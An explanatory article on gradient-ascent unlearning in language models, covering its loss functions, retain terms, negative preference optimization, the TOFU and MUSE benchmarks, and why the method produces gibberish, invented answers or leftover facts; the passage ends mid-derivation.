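# How gradient-ascent unlearning fails: broken text, invented answers and facts left behind

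## What gradient-ascent unlearning tries to do

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen some chosen part of its training data. Gradient-ascent unlearning is the simplest way to attempt this with a large language model. Ordinary training raises the probability that the model gives to the text in its training data. Gradient ascent runs the same procedure in reverse on the text to be removed, which lowers that text's probability. It is much harder to control what the model produces instead. The model may write gibberish, invent an answer, lose unrelated abilities, or still give part of the unwanted fact in other words.

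Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people ask for their personal data to be deleted, but a language model can reproduce such data long after training. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) cites the case of Iruda, a South Korean chatbot that led to a privacy lawsuit in 2021 after it generated real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Retraining the model without the offending text would solve the problem, but it takes too much computation to repeat for every request. For a model with 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), Jang and colleagues estimate that retraining would take about 3.5 million times as much computation as gradient ascent.

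### Lowering the probability of an answer

A language model writes by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one; the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

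p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose we ask a model about the occupations of the parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author. The recorded answer is that her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed. If the model gives "civil" a probability of 0.9 when it reaches the father's job, and then gives "engineer" 0.95, the two words together have probability 0.855. Such products become tiny over a long answer, so researchers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum called the log-likelihood of the answer. It is zero if the model gives every token probability 1 and negative otherwise. For the two words here, it is about −0.16. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the negative of the log-likelihood, called the prediction loss.

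For unlearning, the developer divides the data in two. The forget set holds the question-answer pairs or texts whose influence is to go, and the retain set holds the data on which the model should behave as before. The gradient-ascent (GA) loss is the average log-likelihood over the forget set:

GA loss = E[log p(y | x)], for (x, y) in the forget set

Here E denotes the average, and the training software minimizes the result. This is the same as maximizing the prediction loss, or climbing its slope, which is why the method is called "ascent". If the probability of "civil engineer" fell from 0.855 to 0.005, its log-likelihood would drop from −0.16 to −5.3, which would count as progress under the GA loss.

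*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rationale. The original training lowered the loss on the forget set and the retain set together, so raising the loss on the forget set alone should approximately undo that set's effect on the model. The approximation is loose because gradient ascent starts from the finished model and follows the gradient there, rather than retracing the steps by which the model learned the facts. The log-probability of the forget text also has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it indefinitely. This leads to what Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse, the rapid loss of general ability and readable output.

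The GA loss also contains nothing about the retain set. Most versions of the method therefore add a retain term, an extra part of the loss that rewards the model for staying as it was on other data. One common choice is ordinary training on the retain set, with the cross-entropy loss:

cross-entropy term = −E[log p(y | x)], for (x, y) in the retain set

The other common choice compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original. At each position in a retain-set answer, it computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their two sets of next-token probabilities:

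KL term = E[Σ p_original(v) × log(p_original(v) / p_current(v))], summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. It grows quickly when the current model gives almost no probability to a token that the original found likely. The cross-entropy term looks only at the recorded token at each position, whereas the KL term holds the whole spread of probabilities in place, including those of reasonable alternatives. (Some researchers, Zhang and colleagues among them, swap the two models in the formula, which changes the penalty somewhat.)

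A developer adds one of these terms to the GA loss and minimizes the sum. With the cross-entropy term, the method is called "gradient difference". The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) presents it with a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 gives pure gradient ascent, 1 gives ordinary training on the retain set, and 0.5 gives the standard mixture. The survey calls this family of methods the most direct and most widely used approach to unlearning in language models.

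Neither retain term applies to the answer to the Hsiao Yun-Hwa question. The GA loss penalizes one answer to that question without specifying which answer should become likely instead.

### From memorized passages to unwanted answers

As far as they knew, Jang and colleagues were the first to use gradient ascent to remove particular token sequences from a language model. They worked with GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models, at 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They targeted 200-token passages that the models had memorized from their training data, and they used no retain term.

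The experimenters used two measures to decide when to stop. Memorization accuracy is the share of positions in a passage at which the model's top choice for the next token matches the actual one. To measure extraction likelihood, they gave the model openings of varying length from the passage, let it continue, and counted how many of the ten-token runs in its continuation also occurred in the original. They counted a set of passages as forgotten once both measures had fallen below their average for text that the model had never seen. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, this meant reducing memorization accuracy from 92% to about 33%. The target for accuracy was above zero because a competent model predicts many of the tokens in any ordinary passage.

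Forgetting 32 passages at a time barely reduced the larger models' average accuracy on nine multiple-choice and similar tests. It fell from 52.3% to 51.9% in the largest model and from 49.8% to 49.7% in the middle one, compared with a drop from 43.4% to 39.9% in the smallest. Scores on four dialogue tasks, where the model has to write its own text, fell further in the two smaller models, from 11.5 to 8.5 in the middle one and from 9.4 to 2.6 in the smallest. Forgetting 128 passages at once substantially damaged models of every size, but forgetting the same passages in four successive batches of 32 did almost no damage.

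In one of their examples, the 1.3-billion-parameter model could complete a publisher's list of office addresses almost exactly before unlearning. Afterwards it reproduced about 3% of the continuation, and the rest was loosely connected phrases about levels and publishers.

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, extended the method from memorized passages to unwanted behaviour (harmful replies, copyrighted text and false statements). They gave three reasons for choosing gradient ascent. First, it needs only examples of bad output, which are cheap to collect, while the usual way of training a model on human preferences also needs examples of good output, which people have to write. Second, it takes about as much computation as light fine-tuning (a short round of further training). Third, they expected a very large model to have "more capacity to tolerate operations like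 GA" than the small classifiers that had given gradient ascent its reputation among specialists as a crude tool liable to cause unexpected behaviour.

Jang and colleagues' comparison of model sizes gives this expectation some support, but Yao and colleagues' own experiments give it less. They applied plain gradient ascent to OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful examples had climbed to around 60, yet the model still gave harmful replies. It stopped giving them only after about 1,000 batches, when it answered harmful prompts with blank space or nonsense. By then it also answered innocent questions with nonsense. When asked which language everybody in Europe speaks, it repeatedly printed a heading for an answer but no answer.

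Yao and colleagues responded by adding two terms. One trained the model to answer the harmful prompts with random, unrelated replies. The other was the KL retain term, which protected normal performance better than cross-entropy did in their trials. They also recommended training for three to five times as many batches after the loss had risen to an abnormal level, which is nearly the opposite of the stopping rule Jang and colleagues had used.

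Yao and colleagues wanted the model's new output to differ as much as possible from the unwanted output. They said they were not trying to match a model trained without the forget set, and they accepted nonsense as a result because the model had no examples of good answers to learn from. Their method met this aim in a test on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. After they trained it on the first Harry Potter novel, it leaked text from the book on 81% of their attempts to extract it. After gradient ascent it leaked on none, and its completions were mostly a single repeated character. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, still defines unlearning this way, requiring the output to differ substantially from the recorded answer.

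### TOFU and the retrained model

A person who wants their biography removed from a chatbot may need something more exact than a large deviation from the original model. The natural standard is a model retrained on everything except the forget set. If nobody could tell the unlearned model from the retrained one, the forget set would have no influence left to remove. With a real chatbot, however, nobody has the retrained model for comparison.

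Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *TOFU* by inventing the facts. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) is a benchmark, a fixed set of data and scores for comparing methods. It contains 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, or 4,000 pairs. GPT-4 wrote the pairs from attributes the researchers had fixed in advance, such as birthplace, genre and the parents' occupations. Since these people do not exist, a model can learn about them only by being fine-tuned on the TOFU pairs. Retraining therefore takes little compute, because the experimenter only has to fine-tune the same starting model again without the authors to be forgotten. The three tasks remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, which correspond to 2, 10 or 20 authors. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, count TOFU among the three most cited and used benchmarks in the field.

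Maini and colleagues score the answers in several ways, including ROUGE-L recall, which measures overlap in wording. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the recorded answer and the model's answer, even if other words come between them, and divides its length by the length of the recorded answer. Fine-tuning on TOFU raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 0.36 to 0.98. The score started well above zero because an answer can match many words without containing the fact. Suppose a model replies that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father was a renowned makeup artist, and her mother worked as a diligent and dedicated research scientist. Both occupations are wrong, but the reply shares eight of the recorded answer's 21 words in order (Hsiao, Yun, Hwa, father, a, and, her, mother), for a score of 0.38.

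The truth ratio tests whether the model still favours the true answer over false ones, whatever it happens to write. For each question, GPT-4 supplied a paraphrase of the true answer and five false answers on the same template. If the paraphrase has the author Carmen Montenegro writing historical fiction, for instance, a false version has her writing romance. The ratio is

truth ratio = (average probability of the false answers) / (probability of the paraphrased true answer)

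with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. A model that has learned the fact gives a low ratio. For a model without it, true and false answers should look about equally plausible, though the ratio will vary from question to question with how natural each answer sounds.

Forget quality is then the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with the retrained model's. For each model, the test plots the share of questions with a ratio below any given value, then takes the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a gap that large if both sets of ratios came from the same source. A value near 1 means the test found no difference, and researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

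Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, especially with few questions. Maini and colleagues ran the test on a fine-tuned model that had undergone no unlearning. Its forget quality was about 10⁻¹⁹ on the 20-author task and 0.0005 on the two-author task, which has only 40 questions. A model that has unlearned nothing therefore starts much closer to the passing mark when the forget set is small, so forget qualities from different tasks are not comparable.

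Model utility measures how well the model performs outside the forget set. It combines three measures (ROUGE-L recall, the probability of the correct answer and a version of the truth ratio) on three sets of questions, which cover the remaining fictitious authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine resulting numbers, so a single very low value greatly reduces it. If eight were 0.9 and the ninth 0.01, an ordinary average would be 0.80 and the harmonic mean 0.08.

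Dorna and colleagues later checked how well such scores detect knowledge. They trained 30 models on the facts and 30 without them, then measured how reliably each score separated the two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The truth ratio reached 0.95 and ROUGE 0.79.

### Four kinds of answer

After unlearning, a model can respond to the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents in four ways. The makeup-artist answer below paraphrases real model output, and the other three are illustrative examples.

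| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Gibberish | Her father work work work work work |
| Fabricated substitute | Her father was a makeup artist and her mother a research scientist. |
| Partial or reworded true answer | Her father designed roads and bridges for a living. |
| Admission of ignorance | I don't have that information. |

All four responses avoid repeating the recorded answer, so any of them could satisfy a developer who wants only to stop the model from reciting it. They would affect Hsiao Yun-Hwa very differently if she were real. The reworded answer reveals her father's profession, but its ROUGE-L recall is only 0.14 because just three words match the recorded answer in order. By that score, the fact looks more thoroughly forgotten than it does in the makeup artist answer.

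Researchers disagree about which outcome to aim for. Yao and colleagues preferred no answer to a wrong one. *MEOW* (2024), which proposes a rival unlearning method, classes blanks, refusals and nonsense as "hard" unlearning and wrong but understandable answers as "soft" unlearning. It aims for soft unlearning, arguing that the hard kind would spoil a general-purpose chatbot for its users.

Asking a retrained model may not settle the question, because it can invent answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested one in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. The makeup artist and the research scientist come from that model's answers, though it was not trained on any text about Hsiao Yun-Hwa. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged its answers across the forget set of the 10% task and classed 74% of them as hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements. The answers'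 average ROUGE-L recall against the correct answers was 0.41.

The retrained model had just been trained on 3,600 question-answer pairs about authors new to it, almost all with full, confident answers, so it kept answering in the same way. A commercial assistant trained extensively to admit ignorance might decline to answer instead. Yuan and colleagues add that this can't be tested on such a system, because the training data are too vast for anyone to find and remove every passage about one person. Whether guesses like the retrained model's should count as a failure of unlearning is disputed.

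Comparison with the retrained model shows that unlearning can make an answer too unlikely. Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on the 10% task, using a forgetting score that is higher when less knowledge remains. The retrained model scored 0.31, because even without the facts it gives the true answers some probability and matches some of their wording. Gradient difference scored 0.97 but came last of the eight overall, largely because its behaviour was so far from the retrained model's that its privacy score was close to zero.

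## Why the loss never stops pushing

In Dorna and colleagues' comparison, gradient difference overshot the retrained model because the gradient-ascent loss has no point at which an answer counts as forgotten. Training keeps lowering the answer's probability for as long as it runs, and each step changes parameters that the model also needs for other answers.

### A loss with no floor

The GA loss is a log-probability, so it has no lower limit. If the model gives "civil engineer" a probability of one in a million, the loss is −13.8. At one in a trillion, it is −27.6. The model would almost never write the words in either case, so the drop from one in a million to one in a trillion makes no practical difference. Yet it lowers the loss by exactly as much as the drop from certainty to one in a million.

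Training can produce such drops in two ways, as *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out. It can lower the recorded token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, or it can raise the logits of other tokens until the recorded one has almost no share left. (The lost probability goes mainly to the alternatives the model already found most likely, which is known as the squeezing effect.)

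A loss without a floor would do little harm if the updates shrank as the answer became unlikely. Zhang and colleagues use a simple classifier to show that they do not shrink. The classifier sorts an input x, which is a list of numbers, into one of K classes. Each class l has its own list of parameters θ_l, and the product θ_l · x is its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

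p_l = exp(θ_l · x) / Σ exp(θ_k · x), summed over all K classes

The last layer of a language model does the same, with one class for each token in the vocabulary. If l is the recorded answer, the gradient of the GA loss with respect to θ_l is

gradient = (1 − p_l) × x

and each training step subtracts a small multiple of this from θ_l. When p_l is 0.95, the factor in brackets is only 0.05. It rises to 0.5 when p_l is 0.5 and to 0.99 when p_l is 0.01, and from there it stays at practically 1 however small the probability becomes. Training therefore pushes most gently while the model still knows the answer, and hardest after the model has forgotten it. Ordinary training has the same factor with the opposite sign, and there it works as a brake: as the model learns an answer, p_l approaches 1 and the updates fade away. Gradient ascent moves p_l in the other direction, so the brake comes off.

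*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) traces the problem to the same cause through a different analysis. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, and dividing by p enlarges the gradient most for tokens that training has already made unlikely. In a softmax model, this exactly cancels the shrinking of p's gradient near zero, which leaves a constant push. The paper's remedy, weighted gradient ascent, multiplies each token's term by the model's current probability for that token. The gradient factor then becomes p(1 − p), which shrinks to zero as p does. Under plain GA, the paper's measure of harm to other data closely followed the effect on the forget set in both size and trend.

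In a full network, the gradient depends on both how the loss changes with the logits and how strongly each parameter affects the logits. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* that the first part never exceeds √2 in length but does not vanish either. The second part can grow as the parameters drift. *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) reports that gradient ascent made the overall gradient larger, with a risk of runaway growth.

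### Linear and logarithmic drift

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) to restore the brake. They adapted it from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats each recorded answer in the forget set as rejected and does without a preferred one. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. The loss is

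NPO loss = (2/β) × E[log(1 + r^β)], for the answers in the forget set

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Without the 1 inside the logarithm this would be the GA loss again, apart from a constant and a factor of 2. With it, the loss cannot fall below zero. The gradient for each answer is GA's gradient multiplied by a weight:

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

The table shows the weight for β = 0.1. The second row is the fall of "civil engineer" from 0.855 to 0.005.

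| log r | r | GA's weight | NPO's weight W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −5.1 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.75 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 1 | 0.54 |
| −50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 1 | 0.013 |

Training starts from the original model, where r is 1, so the first NPO step has the same gradient as a GA step. The weight then falls slowly and is still above one half when the whole answer has become 22,000 times less likely. For a 30-token answer, that is an average drop of only 28% in probability per token. A smaller β makes the weight fall even more slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns into GA.

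Zhang and colleagues prove how fast each method drifts in a setting simple enough to analyze exactly. The model is a two-class logistic classifier, which computes the probability of class 1 from a single logit, θ · x. The forget set has n examples, and the model has at least n parameters. The theorem assumes that the inputs have bounded length and that different inputs are nearly at right angles to each other. Training uses plain gradient descent with step size η. Let D(t) be the distance that the logits on the forget set have moved after t steps, meaning the square root of the summed squared changes. Then, for every t from 1 upwards,

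GA: c₁ηt/√n ≤ D(t) ≤ c₂ηt/√n

NPO: a√n × log(1 + b₁ηt/n) ≤ D(t) ≤ a√n × log(1 + b₂ηt/n)

where a, b₁, b₂, c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on t or n. (The NPO result also needs η to be at most 1.) In words, GA moves away from the initial model linearly in the number of steps, and NPO moves away logarithmically. GA's push stays constant, so equal numbers of steps produce equal movement. Under NPO, all movement so far weakens the next push.

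Suppose a step at full weight lowers an answer's log-probability by 1. GA lowers it by 100 after 100 steps, by 1,000 after 1,000 steps and by 10,000 after 10,000 steps. With β = 0.1, NPO lowers it by about 29, 53 and 76 after the same numbers of steps.

NPO therefore never stops completely. Zhang and colleagues accept this because they think some divergence is probably unavoidable when undoing earlier training. Their theorem doesn't directly address damage outside the forget set, since D(t) measures movement only on that set. In the logistic model, an input at right angles to every forget-set example would keep its original prediction however long GA ran. The harm to other answers depends on how much they have in common with the forget set.

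The theorem's logarithmic rate may also not hold in practice. Zhang and colleagues' own language-model experiments use AdamW, a training algorithm that rescales its steps according to the recent size of the gradient. If W shrinks for every answer at once, AdamW will partly make up for it.

### The training curves on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on TOFU in 2024, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They trained for ten epochs (passes through the forget set) and averaged the results over five random seeds. On the 1% task, where they scored the model after every step, forget quality under GA peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply, with or without a cross-entropy retain term. On the 5% and 10% tasks, it peaked below the passing mark of 0.05 and then dropped to tiny values. On the 5% task, plain GA also quickly drove model utility to zero, and the model wrote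 gibberish.

We would expect a score that measures similarity to the retrained model to rise and then fall, because GA first lowers the probability of the recorded answers towards the retrained model's level and then continues below it.

NPO's forget quality levelled off after several epochs instead. Three versions of NPO were nearly perfect on the 1% task, and only NPO methods passed 0.05 on the 5% task. On the 10% task, only NPO with a cross-entropy retain term kept meaningful forget quality and most of the model's utility. It also passed when the researchers extended the benchmark to forget 20% and 30% of the data. For 50% and 90%, they had to multiply the retain term by 5 and 12, after which the model passed with utility above 0.55. (For these larger tasks, they measured forgetting only on the questions from the 10% task.)

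The retain term protected utility and also improved forgetting. As Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2 on the 10% task, forget quality rose, and it declined only at higher weights. They suspect that the term preserves sentence templates, which the model then fills with wrong names, much as the retrained model does. GA benefited less from the term. In a small experiment with artificial data, GA with a retain term still drifted ever further from the retrained model on the retain set, even though the researchers had set its learning rate to a tenth of NPO's to keep it stable.

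Later results make NPO look less stable than these curves suggest. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) measured the weight W on the 5% task and found most values close to 1 in the first epoch. NPO therefore behaves much like GA early on and can damage utility before W falls. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compiles results on MUSE-News, a benchmark that uses BBC news articles. NPO without a retain term scored 0 out of 100 on questions about the retain set, as did plain GA, while the original model scored 55. Adding a retain term to NPO raised the score to 40.5, but the model then scored 54.6 on the articles it was meant to forget, compared with 33.1 for the retrained model.

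Giving the loss a floor does not guarantee stability either. *Simplicity Prevails* proposes SimNPO, a variant that drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for answer length. The paper reports that utility fell less early on than with NPO. SimNPO's loss in its usual form also cannot fall below zero, yet *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that SimNPO often moved models far from the original and removed much of their utility, even with a retain term.

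### Why early stopping is unreliable

GA improves the model's forget quality before it collapses, so, according to *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), developers typically limit GA to a few epochs. But Zhang and colleagues found that the best stopping time varied greatly from case to case, with no pattern they could discern. On the 5% and 10% tasks, stopping early would not have helped, because GA's forget quality did not reach 0.05 at any epoch.

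Their main comparison already favored GA because they scored every method at the epoch where its forget quality was highest. Finding that epoch requires a retrained model, which a developer working on a real chatbot doesn't have. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each method after its last epoch, which shows whether it stays stable without anyone choosing its best epoch.

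Some stopping rules, such as Jang and colleagues', do not need a retrained model. But their rule did not prevent the damage caused by removing 128 passages at once, and Yao and colleagues had to keep training long after the loss became abnormal. A warning sign that works for one task may appear too late in another, or before any useful forgetting has happened.

Taking smaller steps does not reliably solve the problem. *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning* reports that a lower learning rate slowed training and gave poorer results. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) shows that utility on MUSE collapses as the number of steps grows, both under GA and under a version of NPO with sharpness-aware minimization, a technique meant to make a model less sensitive to small changes in its parameters.

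### How a retain term changes the end point

Yin and colleagues compared 14 unlearning methods on Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They excluded plain GA as a degenerate case because its loss has no stationary point, a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero and training could settle. They ran it only as a counterexample, on the 10% task with the smallest model, where model utility was 0.000. That figure comes from one of the five starting models in the test. In a separate illustration, GA raised the prediction loss on the retain set into the hundreds within about ten steps.

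A retain term can create a place to settle. Suppose that training makes "engineer" less likely in an answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. Answers about other authors contain some of the same phrases, so the change also raises the loss on the retain set, and the retain term pushes back. (About 44% of the two-word sequences in the forget set for the 10% task also occur in the retain set.) Training can come to rest where the two pushes cancel:

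gradient of the GA loss = −λ × gradient of the retain term

Here λ is the weight of the retain term.

Yin and colleagues measured each model's answer margin, which is the log-probability of the recorded token minus that of the most likely alternative, at the position in each answer where the model was least certain. In the retrained 1-billion-parameter model, the average margin was −4.01, so the recorded token was typically about 55 times less likely than the alternative. After gradient difference, the average was −2.33, or about ten times less likely. Across the 14 methods and three model sizes, 41 of the 42 results were above the retrained model's margin, a pattern the researchers call the margin cliff.

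Gradient difference caused too little forgetting by this measure, but too much in Dorna and colleagues' comparison. The two studies used different measures, and the balance point also depends on the model and the training settings. The balance can be fragile. In the one exception among the 42 results, gradient difference took the 8-billion-parameter model past the retrained model's margin (−5.42 against −4.93) but left it with a utility of only 0.001.

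Yin and colleagues explain the cliff with a theorem that rests on a strong assumption. If the recorded token has probability p, the most likely other token has probability at most 1 − p, so the margin is at least log(p/(1 − p)). The theorem assumes that the retain term keeps the average of log(p/(1 − p)) above some floor, which keeps the average margin above that floor too. If the floor is higher than the retrained model's margin, there is a cliff.

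For NPO the assumption is plausible, because the push on the forget set fades while the retain term keeps pulling. GA's push does not fade, so the retain term has to overpower it, and the researchers assume this rather than derive it. Their measurements met the condition for gradient difference in the two smaller models but not in the largest. A retain term makes stability possible but does not guarantee it, because the GA part can still fall without limit, which leaves the combined loss with no floor.

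One drawback of NPO is that W depends on the probability of the whole answer, so once training has made one important word very unlikely, the push on all the other words fades too. This may be partly why NPO models sometimes still state the fact with different wording.

Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned the unlearned models on 20 question-answer pairs from the forget set, then tested them on the remaining pairs. The average ROUGE-L score reached 0.41. They interpret this as recovery of the forgotten facts, but a 7-billion-parameter retrained model also scores about 0.41 on TOFU, so some of the overlap may come only from sentence patterns.

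Margin calibration, the proposed remedy, adds a short round of training that pushes the margin down, with a push that weakens once the margin is below the retrained model's. It reduced the average score after the attack to 0.18 but also lowered average model utility from 0.27 to 0.11. Only 2 of the 14 methods then passed the 0.05 mark for forget quality. For gradient difference on the smallest model, the margin overshot its target by 91, even though the push was designed to weaken.

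### Smoothed gradient ascent

Pang and colleagues try to stabilize GA by giving the model something to learn while it forgets. Their method, smoothed gradient ascent, combines each forget-set example with K − 1 "normal" examples. These can be similar question-answer pairs from the retain set, safe replies such as "I don't know", or text that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini has written for the purpose. A smoothing rate s determines the weights, where a positive weight means learning and a negative one means unlearning:

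weight of the forget-set example = −1 + s(K − 1)/K

weight of each normal example = −s/K

Setting s to 0 gives plain GA. A negative s trains the model on the normal examples but also strengthens the ascent. With K = 5 and s = −2, the forget-set example has a weight of −2.6 and the four normal examples have a weight of 0.4 each. The weights always add up to −1. The forget-set example's weight is negative for every value of s the method allows, so the loss still has no lower bound.

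Pang and colleagues derive an ideal rate, which makes the combined update as short as possible. This rate changes as the model changes, so in practice they fix s in advance and try several values. The table gives the best result on each measure.

| Test and model | Original model | Plain GA | Smoothed GA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality, TOFU 1% task, Llama 2 7B | 0.000004 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Forget quality, TOFU 1% task, OPT-2.7B | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.405 |
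| Perplexity after unlearning Harry Potter, Llama 2 7B | 9.0 | 47.3 | 11.5 |
| Perplexity after unlearning Harry Potter, OPT-2.7B | 15.6 | 1.1 × 10⁷¹ | 670,000 |
| Score on the retain set, MUSE-News, Llama 2 7B | 55.2 | 0 | 1.9 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing among. OPT has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would score about 50,000. The smoothed model scores 670,000, which is still much worse, even though smoothing cut perplexity by a factor of about 10^65. Average accuracy on nine other tests recovered better. It was 0.48 for the original model, 0.37 after plain GA and 0.45 with smoothing.

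The results depend heavily on the smoothing rate. With s = −0.2, OPT's perplexity was even higher than under plain GA. For Llama 2, the rate that gave the lowest perplexity left the model slightly further from the retrained model's behaviour on the Harry Potter text than plain GA did. The results also depend on the source of the normal examples. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them for the TOFU task, Llama 2's best forget quality rose from 0.007 to 0.27, but the smaller Phi-1.5B's fell from 0.10 to 0.007. On MUSE-News, Pang and colleagues count the retain-set score of 1.9 as a pass because the criterion only requires a score above zero, but a model that has lost over 95% of its original score is hardly usable. Smoothing can therefore reduce the damage, but it does not remove the instability.

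### Setting the end point in advance

Huang and colleagues argue that reweighting the losses cannot fix gradient ascent. They combined a retain loss with either ascent or ordinary training on the forget set and varied the weight of the forget-set loss. At every weight, ascent reduced utility more than ordinary training did and moved the model further from the original.

Their own method avoids ascent altogether. It first trains a copy of the model to memorize the forget set even better, with a KL retain term to protect other answers. It then moves the original model's parameters in the opposite direction:

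θ_forget = θ_original + α × (θ_original − θ_memorized)

The loss for memorizing has a lower bound, so this training can converge, and the developer sets how far to move with α. On MUSE-News with α = 4, the model scored 1.6 on the articles to be forgotten and 54.9 on the retain set, while plain GA scored 0 on both. On TOFU, forget quality for Llama 2 7B was 0.014 under GA and 0.063 with α = 4, but it fell to 0.032 with α = 8.

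A developer therefore still has to choose α well, but a poor choice does much less harm than stopping GA too late. With α = 8, the retain-set score on MUSE-News was still 49.5. The method was less successful at hiding that the model had seen the articles. No version brought MUSE's privacy score within the target range of −5 to 5, and the closest score was −18.4.

*BLADE* (2026) still trains directly on the forget set but builds a cut-off into the loss. It trains the model to be uncertain, measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities. Entropy peaks at log V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Once the entropy at some position in an answer reaches a chosen fraction of that maximum, the gradient there becomes exactly zero and stays zero unless later updates bring the entropy back below that level. The cut-off limits how far training pushes the model at each position,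 but it doesn't determine which token the model will write there.

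## Where the removed probability goes

At each position, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so if training makes the recorded token less likely, other tokens must become more likely. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that this kind of unlearning can only displace probability, and that some of it will go to words with the same meaning as the suppressed ones. The gradient of the GA loss determines how much each token gains.

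### One step of gradient ascent

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The author was born in", and the recorded answer, or target, is Brussels. To keep the arithmetic short, let the vocabulary contain only four words, and let training change each word's logit directly. (In a real model the logits come from shared parameters, which matters later.) The log-probability of the target is

log p_target = z_target − log Σ exp(z_k), summed over all the words

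where z is a word's logit. Raising the target's own logit increases this quantity at the rate 1 − p_target. Raising the logit of another word k decreases it at the rate p_k, because that word then takes a larger share of the total. A gradient-ascent step of size h therefore makes two kinds of change:

change in the target's logit = −h × (1 − p_target)

change in the logit of every other word k = +h × p_k

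The increases add up to exactly the amount that the target's logit loses, and each word receives a part of it in proportion to its current probability. To find the new probabilities, multiply each old one by the exponential of its logit's change, then divide by the new total. With h = 1:

| Word | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels (target) | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.44 |
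| Ghent | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.44 |
| Paris | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.11 |
| banana | 0.01 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Ghent has drawn level with Brussels after one step, and has taken almost nine-tenths of the probability that Brussels lost.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) gives a simpler account, in which only the target's logit falls. The other words then keep their ratios to one another, and as the target's probability approaches zero, each of them approaches p_k / (1 − p_target). Ghent would end at 0.75, Paris at 0.225 and banana at 0.025. This explains how a synonym in second place can take over from the target, but it leaves out the rise in the other logits. Repeating the full step gives a more lopsided result:

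| Steps | Brussels | Ghent | Paris | banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The probability of "Paris" rises for two steps and then falls, even though training never pushes its logit down. By the fifth step, the probability is lower than it was at the start.

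### When the target is already unlikely

The reversal for Paris is easier to see if Brussels starts at 0.01. Here is one step with h = 1 again, with Rome in place of banana:

| Word | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels (target) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |
| Ghent | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.68 |
| Paris | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.25 |
| Rome | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.06 |

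Brussels could lose at most 0.01 of probability, but Ghent gained 0.08, nearly all of it from Paris and Rome. Paris and Rome lost probability even though their logits rose, because Ghent's logit rose more and a word's probability depends on how its logit compares with the others.

For small steps, a word's log-probability changes by the change in its own logit minus the average change across all the words, weighted by probability. Working this out gives a simple test. An alternative k gains only if

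p_k + p_target > Σ p_j², summed over all the words including the target

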